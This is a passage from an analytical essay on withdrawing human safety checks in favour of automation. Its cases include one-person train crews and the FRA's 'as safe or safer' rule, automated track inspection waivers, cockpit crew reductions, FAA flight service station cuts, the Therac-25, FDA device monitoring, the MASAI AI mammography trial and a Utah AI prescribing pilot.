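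The largest railroads need approval from the FRA to run one-person crews, and so does any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one. They must submit a risk assessment that identifies each hazard, calculates the risk, and explains how they will reduce it. The FRA approves the plan if it finds it "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew. The proposed rule had required only that the plan be "consistent with railroad safety". The agency said the new wording gave a clearer baseline, and it does, because the old wording didn't specify how much safety was enough.

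The new wording also moves the burden of proof to the railroad. Before 2024, a railroad could cut its crew from two people to one unless somebody showed that this would raise the accident rate on the same line with the same equipment. A railroad that needs approval must now show that the cut would not raise it. Suppose the best evidence puts the accident rate with one person between 0.8 and 1.5 times the rate with two. On that evidence, the old rule allows the cut and the new one forbids it.

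Accident statistics are unlikely to show soon whether one-person crews are less safe. Suppose their rate of human-factor accidents is 20 percent higher than the 2022 rate of 1.34 per million train miles. A researcher would need data from about 120 million train miles with one-person crews to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A railroad that ran a million such miles a year would take more than a century to produce that much data. We should therefore expect to find no evidence of harm even if one-person crews cause moderate harm.

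The same problem affects the exception for established one-person trains. The FRA considered two years a reasonable length for a safety record. At the 2022 rate, a railroad running 100,000 train miles a year has about a 76 percent chance of having no human-factor accident in two years. If its one-person crews are twice as dangerous as average, the chance is still 59 percent. A clean two-year record is therefore weak evidence of safety, though the added requirements for alerters and emergency plans make the exception easier to defend.

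It is reasonable to make the railroads prove their case, because they know how many miles their trains run with each size of crew, and they keep the savings while people beside the track bear part of the risk. The main objection is that the rule may prevent them from gathering the proof. The largest railroads have no one-person main-line service to study, and evidence from short American lines or European networks may not apply to a three-mile freight train. The industry called the test "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". A risk assessment avoids some of this difficulty because a railroad can prepare one before running any one-person trains, but the assessment still needs a figure for how often the second person matters.

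### The Eleventh Circuit's decision

Railroads and their trade associations challenged the rule, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld it 2–1 on August 11, 2026. Judge Rosenbaum wrote for the majority that the FRA did not have to wait for enough one-person trains to crash before acting. She quoted an earlier ruling: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." The majority held that the agency could rely on research into how crews share their work, first-hand accounts, and its own predictions. Rosenbaum also noted that the railroads had produced no evidence that crew size makes no difference.

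The court asked only whether the agency had acted reasonably, a standard it called "exceedingly deferential", so the decision does not establish that two-person crews are safer. The court also found that the railroads had raised their general objection to the evidence too late, but it considered and rejected the objection anyway.

Judge Branch, dissenting, argued that the FRA had reversed itself on little new evidence. It relied on six research reports that it had found insufficient in 2019. Its evidence on longer trains covered 2008 to 2017, before the withdrawal, and its concern about new technology dated from a 2009 report. It had not linked the rise in human error to crew size. These are fair criticisms of the agency's claim that circumstances had changed, but they are less damaging to the rule itself, since the FRA may have been wrong in 2019 to treat missing data as reassuring.

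Her objection on costs is harder to answer. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork and equipment. It left out the wages of conductors whom railroads might otherwise have dropped, reasoning that a railroad could apply for approval. The majority accepted this and called the railroads' fears about the approval process speculation. But when the judges asked at the hearing, the agency said it expected two people to remain the general rule. In that case the forgone savings are a real cost, even if it is worth paying. The FRA did not quantify the safety benefits either, so it had no number for LhC, the harm the second person prevents, or for S, the wages saved.

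For the largest railroads, the dispute belongs in class 5. They wanted the option of running trains with one-person crews, and the regulator made that option conditional on proof.

### What machines and inspectors find

Track inspection raises the same question, but the regulator has allowed railroads to cut human inspections in order to collect the missing data. Rules dating from 1971 require inspectors to look over busy main lines twice a week. Railroads can now also measure the track automatically, with instruments on a rail vehicle that often travels in an ordinary train. The instruments record the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails and whether they are level.

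The Association of American Railroads (2025) says the machines find defects invisible to the eye and measure the track under the weight of a train, which an inspector on the ground cannot do. It adds that faults in the ties, spikes and ballast (the stones under the track) typically show up in the track's geometry as well.

In the World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026), a CSX inspector says that automated inspection cannot detect cracks in joints and switches or identify causes of defects, such as poor drainage. The inspector also says that the measuring trains tended to run over the same tracks every time, missing others in the inspector's territory. The site opposes the cuts. The track workers' union says machines can detect 26 percent of defects, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026).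 The union has an interest in the dispute, and its figure doesn't account for how likely each defect is to derail a train. It wants more automated inspection, but in addition to human inspections.

The value of each method depends on the defect. Suppose an inspection takes place every T days and has a probability p of finding a particular defect. The defect appears on average T/2 days before the next inspection, and inspectors then miss it 1/p − 1 times on average before they find it. The average delay is therefore

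T(1/p − 1/2).

If an inspector has a one-in-ten chance of noticing a small geometry fault on each visit, inspecting twice a week will find it after about 33 days on average. A machine that runs monthly and never misses the fault will find it after about 15. But if a joint has a crack that the machine cannot detect and an inspector notices half the time, inspecting twice a week will find it after about five days on average, and inspecting once a week after ten and a half. Adding the machine and removing one weekly visit would therefore find the geometry fault sooner but the cracked joint later.

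### The pilot programmes

In 2018 the FRA began approving tests in which the largest railroads combined automated track measurement with fewer visual inspections. BNSF received a waiver in January 2021 to extend its test to more routes. The agency refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern in 2022 and then ended the remaining tests. ITIF (2022), a technology think tank, criticised the refusal and argued that outdated regulations and union opposition were holding back a useful safety tool.

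The tests provided more evidence about how the machines performed than about the effects of removing inspectors. Several railroads never reduced their visual inspections below the legal minimum, so their results could not show the effect of inspecting less often than the law requires. The FRA concluded that automated measurement had potential safety benefits and needed a fuller assessment. Its advisory committee closed the subject without agreement in March 2024, after a working group had met 11 times.

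Congress had meanwhile asked whether the technology could detect every defect covered by the track standards. The Federal Railroad Administration replied with *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023). Vantuono, writing in the trade press (*FRA to Congress*), found no definitive conclusions in it. In a proposed rule the following year, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) praised the speed and accuracy of geometry measurement but said it was no substitute for visual inspection.

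### The 2025 waiver

In April 2025 the railroads' association asked for a much larger cut in inspections. Larsen and Titus (2025), two senior House Democrats, objected to both the cut and the extra time for dealing with defects. The FRA granted part of the request on December 5, 2025.

| | Existing rule | Railroads' request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
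| Time to act on a geometry defect | At once | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to act on a severe geometry defect | At once | 48 hours | At once |

The time limits under the waiver start once a qualified person has checked the machine's data. Railroads must measure all main tracks and sidings on the chosen lines at least once a month, which partly addresses the complaint about tracks the machines never visit. The waiver lasts five years, and after the first year the agency will consider whether to allow further cuts.

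In its decision letter, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) said it still needed data to confirm the railroads' claims of earlier detection, fewer injuries to inspectors and better efficiency. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) presented the technology as a complement to visual inspections, although the waiver lets railroads halve the number of these inspections. Under the crew-size rule, a large railroad must show that a one-person train is safe before running it, whereas the track waiver lets railroads cut inspections first and collect the evidence while operating with fewer.

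The waiver has a safeguard that the caboose removals lacked. If a group of lines has more than 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, or more than 0.1 severe ones, the railroad must return to two visits a week until the figures improve. A railroad can do this quickly only if it still has enough inspectors.

The trigger also counts only what the machine can measure, so neither figure rises if weekly visits miss more cracked joints. Railroads must also report the defects that inspectors find, but fewer visits will tend to produce fewer reports, which could be mistaken for better track. The clearest warning might then be a derailment. The FRA can partly guard against this by comparing its own inspectors' findings with the railroad's and suspending the waiver if they differ significantly. The waiver belongs in class 2 because the machine works but does less than the visit it replaces.

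CSX notified the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) that it would begin using the waiver on July 1, 2026, according to the union's announcement. The waiver began to cover Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, on August 2. Four trains derailed just west of the city during the year, two of them after that date. But Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced in-person inspections in the region and was using the machines only as a supplement, so the derailments are not evidence against the waiver. The railroad also cannot use its results there to argue for fewer inspections, because the FRA accepts such evidence only from lines where in-person inspections have been cut.

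## Airline cockpits and air traffic services

The "as safe or safer" test for American train crews dates from 2024, but aviation regulators have asked a similar question about cockpits since the 1960s. A manufacturer must show how many people it takes to fly a new airliner safely before the aircraft can enter service. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies this rule in the United States. The FAA also ran ground-based services for pilots, where it cut staff before the automation was ready.

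### The flight engineer

The third member of the cockpit crew was originally a mechanic, whom Pan American began carrying on some aircraft in 1933 to make repairs in flight or at remote airfields (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, 1981). By 1947 airlines were arguing that domestic flights no longer needed an engineer to service the aircraft, control engine power or monitor fuel. Regulators disagreed, and in 1948 they required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified for a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds.

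In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a test of workload. Manufacturers had to show that their proposed crews could do all the work of a flight, including navigation, collision avoidance and running the aircraft's systems. The FAA approved the two-person DC-9 that year and the two-person Boeing 737 in 1967.

In aircraft flown without a flight engineer, automatic systems did part of the engineer's job and the two pilots did the rest. Boeing said its later designs could operate and monitor the aircraft's equipment more reliably than a third crew member. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, replied that much of the engineer's work had moved to the pilots.

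Because the FAA approved a crew size for each type of aircraft, airlines normally stopped using flight engineers by buying aircraft that did not need them. The engineers left at the same time as the old equipment, so there was no interim period. On the 737, some airlines kept a third crew member longer than the rule required. In a dispute at United Airlines, federal arbitrators found that two people should eventually be enough but that a third would contribute to safety while the aircraft was new. United flew the 737 with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. At Wien, a smaller airline, pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and the dispute lasted until 1979.

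### The 1981 task force

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9 with a digital flight guidance system, for two pilots. The pilots' union ALPA objected, and President Reagan appointed a task force to review the decision and advise on the coming Boeing 757 and 767. Its members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an air force general. Given 120 days, they held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits and compiled their own accident data.

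The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) argued that a third crew member added a safety margin when the workload peaked, looked out for other aircraft and could help if a pilot collapsed. It did not generally claim that two-person aircraft were unsafe. Manufacturers and airlines replied that an underused third person grew bored, distracted the others and could see little from the engineer's seat. They also argued that if the engineer collapsed, a pilot would have to leave the controls to deal with it.

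The task force compared accidents on scheduled American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It counted an accident as crew-related if investigators named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
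| Crew-related, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and injuries from turbulence on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of it. Aircraft with three-person crews had a higher crew-related rate per departure but a lower one per hour, because they flew longer trips. Dividing the rate per departure by the rate per hour gives an average flight of about 1.8 hours for these aircraft and 0.9 hours for those with two-person crews. The task force preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports.

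The accident counts are also small. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true two-person rate per departure could plausibly have been anywhere from half to about 1.4 times the three-person rate. McLucas and colleagues called the two records "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded that two-person aircraft were at least as safe. The second statement goes further than the first, because these counts cannot rule out a higher accident rate with two-person crews. A lack of accidents could not settle the argument about train conductors for the same reason.

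The task force had better evidence than the railroads, though. Two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures in 14 years. Because some airlines flew the 737 with two people and others with three, the task force could also compare crew sizes on the same aircraft, and it found no significant difference there either.

Some of the evidence favoured keeping the third crew member. In a voluntary reporting system that NASA ran, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. In 37 percent of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported noticing in time to take evasive action, the third person had seen the other aircraft first. The task force gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them and crew size often had to be inferred. That was reasonable, but such reports are where one would expect to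 find errors that a colleague caught. The accident files could not provide the missing evidence, because none of the investigations had considered crew size as a cause.

The task force unanimously found that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It thought two people could potentially also fly the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to certification. The FAA and the manufacturer, Douglas, had tested the DC-9-80 on representative airline routes, simulating equipment failures and a pilot's collapse. Their main measure of workload counted physical tasks but not mental effort, which ALPA criticized. The task force accepted part of the criticism but found no better method that the FAA could have required.

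It also recommended testing combinations of failures when deciding crew size. Airliners may take off with certain items out of order, and each one can add to the pilots' work. The risk assessment before Southall had left out this kind of problem.

The flight engineer is the clearest example of class 4 so far, although the evidence of equal safety was less conclusive than the task force suggested. ALPA now describes the two-person crew as rigorously tested and proven safe in *Aviation's Safeguard*, which uses the removal of the flight engineer to argue against going down to one pilot.

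### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers then brought two proposals to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies during the cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), the aircraft has only one pilot from take-off to landing. The manufacturers argued that existing cockpit automation made eMCO possible with new procedures, training and some added systems. The commercial attraction is on long flights, which now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns to rest.

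EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres and others to study whether reduced-crew flights could be as safe as flights with two pilots. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines what would change in each task and emergency of a normal two-pilot flight if one pilot were asleep. It draws on a survey of pilots, interviews with industry and two simulator experiments. The simulated rest periods lasted 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed. Under current European guidance, a pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover.

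The hardest problem is detecting that a pilot has collapsed or become confused. In an older simulator study that Rutten and colleagues cite, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice a subtle incapacitation. They found no instrument that could match a human colleague, who can see sweating or odd behaviour and ask a question. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but a collapse at a random moment would then go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as with a second pilot. Cargo flights may have no attendants at all.

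Accident data show how much a second pilot matters when the other is incapacitated. The companion study *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American figures for 1980 to 1989. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases of an incapacitated pilot, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in aircraft with a single pilot. The aircraft also differed in other ways, but for this hazard the share of dangerous events that only the second person catches (h in the break-even sum) must be close to one when no automatic system can take over.

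A tired pilot flying alone may fall asleep without the resting colleague noticing. In one simulator experiment, four-fifths of the crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. Waking the resting pilot does not immediately restore a full crew, because sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. Pilots in the simulator found it hard to obey a fixed waiting time before the woken pilot joined in, especially if that pilot was the captain.

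If the cabin loses pressure suddenly at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time.

The pilot flying alone also loses the colleague's cross-check. One participant in the failure experiment chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. Software might check predictable tasks, but the study found no system that could check every decision. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go about every two hours and the colleague's rest period is longer than that.

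Although some experimental results were unfavourable to eMCO, crews dealt with a simulated engine fire equally well whether or not it followed an interrupted rest. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the test was easier than a real emergency might be. The manufacturers had also not given details of their planned systems, so nobody could assess how well those systems would work.

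In June 2025 the study concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA accepted this for present cockpit designs and said that more research and development was needed first. The target date for its decision has moved from 2027 to 2030. The finding does not establish that eMCO is more dangerous, but the burden of proof was on the manufacturers. The case therefore belongs in class 5.

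EASA now wants to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors pilots' alertness and reduces their workload, and to test it while two pilots are still flying. This is a much better way to gather evidence than removing a pilot and learning from accidents. Pilots in the European survey noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague, probably including severe tiredness, about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. If that figure is roughly right, an airline that used the monitors for 100,000 flight hours would have about 200 cases in which to compare the device with a human, and would also learn how often the device raised a false alarm.

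Pilots' unions oppose the move to smaller crews. ALPA's *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels* calls two qualified, rested pilots an airliner's strongest safety asset and says the move is about cutting costs. Pilots have jobs at stake, as train crews did. The expected savings are also uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit from eMCO, assuming that regulators would not extend crews' permitted duty hours. The saving S in the break-even sum would then be close to zero, and an airline would still have to pay for training and new equipment.

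Small aircraft already have a workable rule for equipment failures. The Honda HA-420, a light business jet, may fly with one pilot if its autopilot and certain other items are available. If the autopilot or any of those items is unavailable, its certificate requires a copilot as well, a condition that was missing at Southall. European regulators accept one pilot in such aircraft partly because they carry fewer people.

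### Flight service stations

The FAA's flight service stations gave pilots, mostly private ones, weather briefings, took their flight plans and helped them when they were in trouble. There were 317 stations in 1981. The FAA planned to merge them into 61 automated stations, where a new computer system would let each specialist handle more calls.

GAO's *Aviation Services* (1988) reports that the FAA's original 1978 plan was to keep staffing steady until the modernisation was nearly complete, so that experienced people would be in place while specialists learned the new system. The FAA dropped this plan in 1982. The government was cutting staff generally, and private flying had declined so much that demand for the stations' services fell by 22 percent between 1981 and 1986. Staffing fell from 4,819 employees in 1981 to an estimated 4,410 in 1987, and the agency asked to cut another 176.

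The automation was meanwhile about two years late, partly because of software problems. The first three automated stations began using the computer system, called Model 1, in February 1986. By autumn 1987 it was at 37 stations, but specialists still had to do some of its intended work by hand. In Miami, reformatting international flight plans took 2.6 staff-days every day. The full version was due in 1990 at the earliest. McLure (1987), in *Effects of Delays in FAA's NAS Plan*, told a Senate subcommittee that all 11 of the FAA's major modernisation systems were between one and eight years late, and that this had delayed the expected savings in staff time from some of them.

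Demand fell faster than staffing, so on average each specialist had roughly 15 percent less work. But a station needs a minimum number of people however few pilots call. Running one around the clock takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week, and four people working five shifts each can cover only 20. The FAA put the minimum at five. A small station that lost its fifth person could lose a whole shift. In April 1987, 79 stations were temporarily closed or working shorter hours because of staff shortages.

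Pilots could still phone another station for a briefing, but local weather observations often stopped. Staff at many stations had begun recording cloud height, visibility and wind every hour, although the FAA had never required it, and government forecasters had come to rely on their reports. A plan based on the staff's official duties would have missed this work.

Congress had noticed the problem in 1982 and passed a law that came close to requiring replacements to be as safe as what they replaced. If the FAA closed a station that made weather observations, it had to provide observations that were at least as good. The agency hired contract observers, who matched the old observations but could not talk to pilots about weather and traffic at the airport. It also hoped to replace the contract observers with automatic instruments. In tests, an early version had failed to meet the agency's requirements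 for four of nine essential measurements, including cloud height and visibility. GAO urged the FAA not to use such instruments until they met the requirements for all nine.

This protection applied to stations that had closed permanently. When a station closed for the night, or for a few weeks because someone was ill, the FAA often made no provision for observations. The case belongs in class 1 for those periods, because the observer was gone and no replacement was working.

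GAO did not link any accident to these gaps. It found no evidence that the consolidation should stop, and thought larger stations would be more efficient. In a sample from January 1987, pilots calling automated stations waited less than two minutes on average in 95 percent of the hours measured, though one waited about 14 minutes. Without figures for the old stations, nobody could tell whether service had become slower.

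GAO mainly advised the FAA to stop cutting specialists until the old stations had closed and it knew how many people the new ones needed. GAO later recorded that the FAA was broadly following this advice and planned to increase staff slightly. The FAA's mistake was to cut specialists before the stations could operate with fewer people, though having fewer may well have been the right long-term aim. A later review reproduced by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, judged that even the 61 automated stations could be merged further without harming safety, because demand was still falling and pilots were moving to online services.

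### The Advanced Automation System

GAO's *FAA's Advanced Automation System* (1986) describes a $3.2 billion FAA project to replace air traffic controllers' computers and automate many of their tasks, in stages starting in 1991. According to an FAA study, the plan with the best return would close about 180 of the terminal facilities that handle traffic around airports and move their work to 23 large centres.

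GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1988) criticised that study for failing to compare the plan properly with alternatives that kept the facilities open. After pressure from GAO, the FAA changed its request for bids so that it could buy the equipment without committing to the closures. This precaution was valuable because the system ran into serious trouble. According to a later GAO report, also titled *Air Traffic Control*, the FAA still had not decided in 1992 how many facilities would receive the system or given Congress a plan for merging them. GAO's *Advanced Automation System* (1994) found that the project had suffered major delays and rising costs from the start.

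The old facilities had to stay in use in the meantime. The FAA paid for interim projects to keep the ageing equipment running, and the delays raised its maintenance and operating costs, but service continued. If the agency had started closing facilities in 1991, relying on the schedule for the new system, it would have had to move controllers and traffic to centres that lacked the equipment for the job. The FAA did not remove the old facilities early, and the case is closest to class 5, although the delay came from the technology as well as from GAO's objections.

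### Why cockpit regulators waited

Certification explains much of the difference between the cockpit and the flight service stations. Regulators must approve an airliner's crew size before the aircraft carries passengers, and the manufacturer has to supply the evidence. The FAA employed the flight service station staff and was also the safety agency. It needed no one else's approval to abandon its own plan to keep the staff, and Congress and GAO could only respond afterward.

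Pilots were also well organised. They could ground an airline by striking, and ALPA had enough influence to get a presidential review of a single certificate. The European study met similar pressure. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) describes growing attention from professional associations and unions, and the project consulted two international pilots' bodies alongside Airbus, Dassault and Embraer. But flight service specialists also had a union, which did not prevent the cuts. The safeguards that strong unions protect are not always useful. United's 737s kept a third crew member for 13 years, although the accident record never showed a clear benefit.

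Airline accidents are hard to overlook, and the number of flights is known, so investigators can calculate an accident rate for each type of aircraft and crew. The effects of missing weather reports are much harder to trace. If a private pilot crashed after flying into low cloud near a station that had closed for the night, the accident would probably be recorded as the pilot's misjudgement of the weather.

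## Medical devices and clinical checks

Aircraft manufacturers have to justify the size of a cockpit crew before the aircraft carries passengers. In medicine, evidence about a new safeguard has sometimes come only after the product was on sale or patients had died. Two more recent projects, in breast screening and prescribing, were set up to collect such evidence while the human check was being withdrawn.

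### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware circuits that kept the beam off if the settings were wrong. On the Therac-25, AECL relied largely on software for this protection.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the fault behind two of the overdoses, both at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. Several parts of the program ran at the same time and shared data.

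1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, and the program stored that mode in shared memory.
2. The part that prepared the beam read the mode, loaded the X-ray settings and began adjusting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electron and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over.
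4. The program was supposed to look for such changes while it waited for the magnets. It looked only while a certain marker was on, and the first of several short waits switched the marker off. It missed any change after that.
5. Another part of the program, which positioned the equipment in the beam's path, did read the new mode and moved everything to the electron position.

The machine's beam was now set for X-rays, but its equipment was positioned for electrons. This is dangerous because X-ray treatment starts with a much stronger electron beam, which a metal target converts into X-rays before it reaches the patient. In the electron position, the target is out of the beam's path. The software seems to have had no check that the beam settings matched the equipment's position, and the screen showed the corrected prescription and "beam ready".

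On March 21, 1986, a patient who should have received 180 rads got an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. The machine stopped and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one, along with the message "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's documentation did not explain. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue, and the patient felt a second shock. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later.

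AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. The clinic put it back into service on April 7. Four days later the same thing happened to another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the message, and found it depended on how fast someone edited the prescription. Skilled operators were therefore most likely to trigger the fault, and an engineer typing carefully would miss it.

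The Therac-20 contained the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the blown fuses to unusual ways of editing the prescription. The hardware circuits had stopped the beam each time, so the bug was only a nuisance. The Therac-20's safety record was therefore poor evidence that the shared software was safe. A human check can also make a machine look safer than it is if nobody records how often the person steps in.

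AECL had little basis for its confidence in the software. Its first safety analysis did not cover the software, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university course page. In September 1985, after an earlier overdose, the company modified its machines and told users that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". This claim weakened a human check that was still in place. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited it to explain why they had not suspected an overdose when a patient developed striped burns that December.

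The Therac-25's software replaced a technical check, not a person, so the case falls outside the six classes and isn't evidence about staffing. It is relevant to how far to trust a replacement that nobody has tested without its backup. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson found that engineers still put too much confidence in software, and that software often controls the remaining hardware backups.

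### Monitoring medical devices after sale

Since 1997, US law has required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider whether controls after sale can reduce the evidence of effectiveness it needs to approve a high-risk medical device. In 2015 guidance, the FDA said it could accept more uncertainty at approval for some devices if the manufacturer collected the remaining data later.

The FDA's main reason was that patients would get important devices sooner. Delay does real harm, especially to someone with no other treatment. Some faults also appear only after years of use or in a small share of patients, and no trial of reasonable size would find them before sale. But the argument depends on monitoring that can find those faults after sale.

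Under the older, passive method, the FDA waits for manufacturers, hospitals and patients to report problems. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that doctors and manufacturers often fail to report and that the reports can be incomplete and unverified. Even accurate reports can mislead, because they do not show how many people have the device. Suppose one hip implant fails in 4 percent of 10,000 patients and another in 2 percent of 100,000, and doctors report one failure in ten. The FDA would then receive 40 reports about the first implant and 200 about the second, although the first is twice as likely to fail.

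Active surveillance avoids this by searching health records, insurance claims and patient registries for signs of trouble. Congress ordered the FDA to set up such a system for devices in 2012. Twelve years later, the work was still at an early stage, according to GAO's *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024). American railroads finished positive train control in about the same amount of time. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that the FDA planned to start with two types of device by December 2024 and expand over the following five years, so even on schedule the system would still have been expanding in 2026.

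FDA officials gave GAO two main reasons for the difficulty. The codes that identify device models seldom appeared in health records and insurance claims, so the records might show that a patient had a hip implant but not which model. The agency also had no settled way to pay for the work and was considering alternative funding sources.

Critics of early approval therefore have a strong point about the interim period. If a manufacturer's study is late and the active system does not exist yet, the FDA has only passive reports. Removing an implant from a patient is also harder than returning a faulty pump. The total harm is harder to assess. GAO cites a 2018 study that potentially linked devices to more than 1.7 million injuries and 83,000 deaths over ten years, but many of those patients were very ill. The figures cannot show how many people stricter review would have saved, or how many would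 have died waiting for a device.

The policy is closest to class 6, because some devices went on sale in the expectation that monitoring would improve. It is a mild case, since FDA reviewers still examined the devices, passive reporting continued throughout, and the 1997 law also covers a manufacturer's studies of its own product, which do not need the national system.

### A second reader for mammograms

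European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because one may see a cancer the other misses. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to do this because they are short of experienced breast radiologists. The second reader is a safeguard like the second driver, but screening programmes can count what each reader finds.

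The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over most of the second reader's work. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes how one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, so the trial measured how well radiologists and software worked together, including any tendency to defer to the software.

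The AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings. If a standard examination takes two readings, the AI group averaged about 1.12, so about 12 percent of the women still had a second reading. The rest, roughly seven in eight, had their examination read by one radiologist instead of two.

The researchers first checked for harm when they had results for 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 6.1 cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers presented this as evidence that detection had not fallen. False positives were 1.5 percent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites a later analysis, in which detection was 29 percent higher with AI, at 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 5.0 without.

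Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those the readers missed. In the newest results, this number was 12 percent lower in the AI group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, and it did. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI group. Specificity, the share of healthy women that screening correctly clears, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

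The European panel considered the extra detections a real benefit because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but a clear fall in interval cancers would be stronger evidence.

MASAI compared one reader with AI to two readers without it. The trial can therefore justify replacing the second reader with AI, but it cannot show that a second reader no longer helps when AI is in use. To test that, researchers would have to compare one reader with two when both arrangements include the software, as a consultancy did for train crews with positive train control. ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, gives some reason to think the second reader would still help. Dembrower and colleagues kept both radiologists and added AI as a third reader, and the three together did better than conventional double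 reading. A programme with enough radiologists might prefer to keep both readers, while one already struggling to find a second reader has a good case for MASAI's arrangement.

MASAI's result also does not automatically carry over to updated software. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. In Norwegian screening data, that version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found by screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5 percent. Under MASAI's rule, about 13 percent of these cancers would have had a single reader with the old version and about 6.5 percent with the new one. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 percent of interval cancers. This update looks like an improvement, but another could make things worse.

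During the trial, the programme withdrew a human check before anyone knew whether the replacement was as safe. This was defensible because a radiologist still read every scan, half the women kept the old arrangement, and the researchers had planned in advance when to look for harm. A screening programme that now adopts the trial's new arrangement, with software that performs at least as well, belongs in class 4.

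### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) that physicians would review the system's work in three stages. They would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it went out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI would prescribe by itself and a physician would review each case afterwards. After that, physicians would check only a weekly sample.

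Other accounts differ on some details. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, says two physicians approve each of the first 100 prescriptions and that the final sample is 10 percent of each month's prescriptions, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

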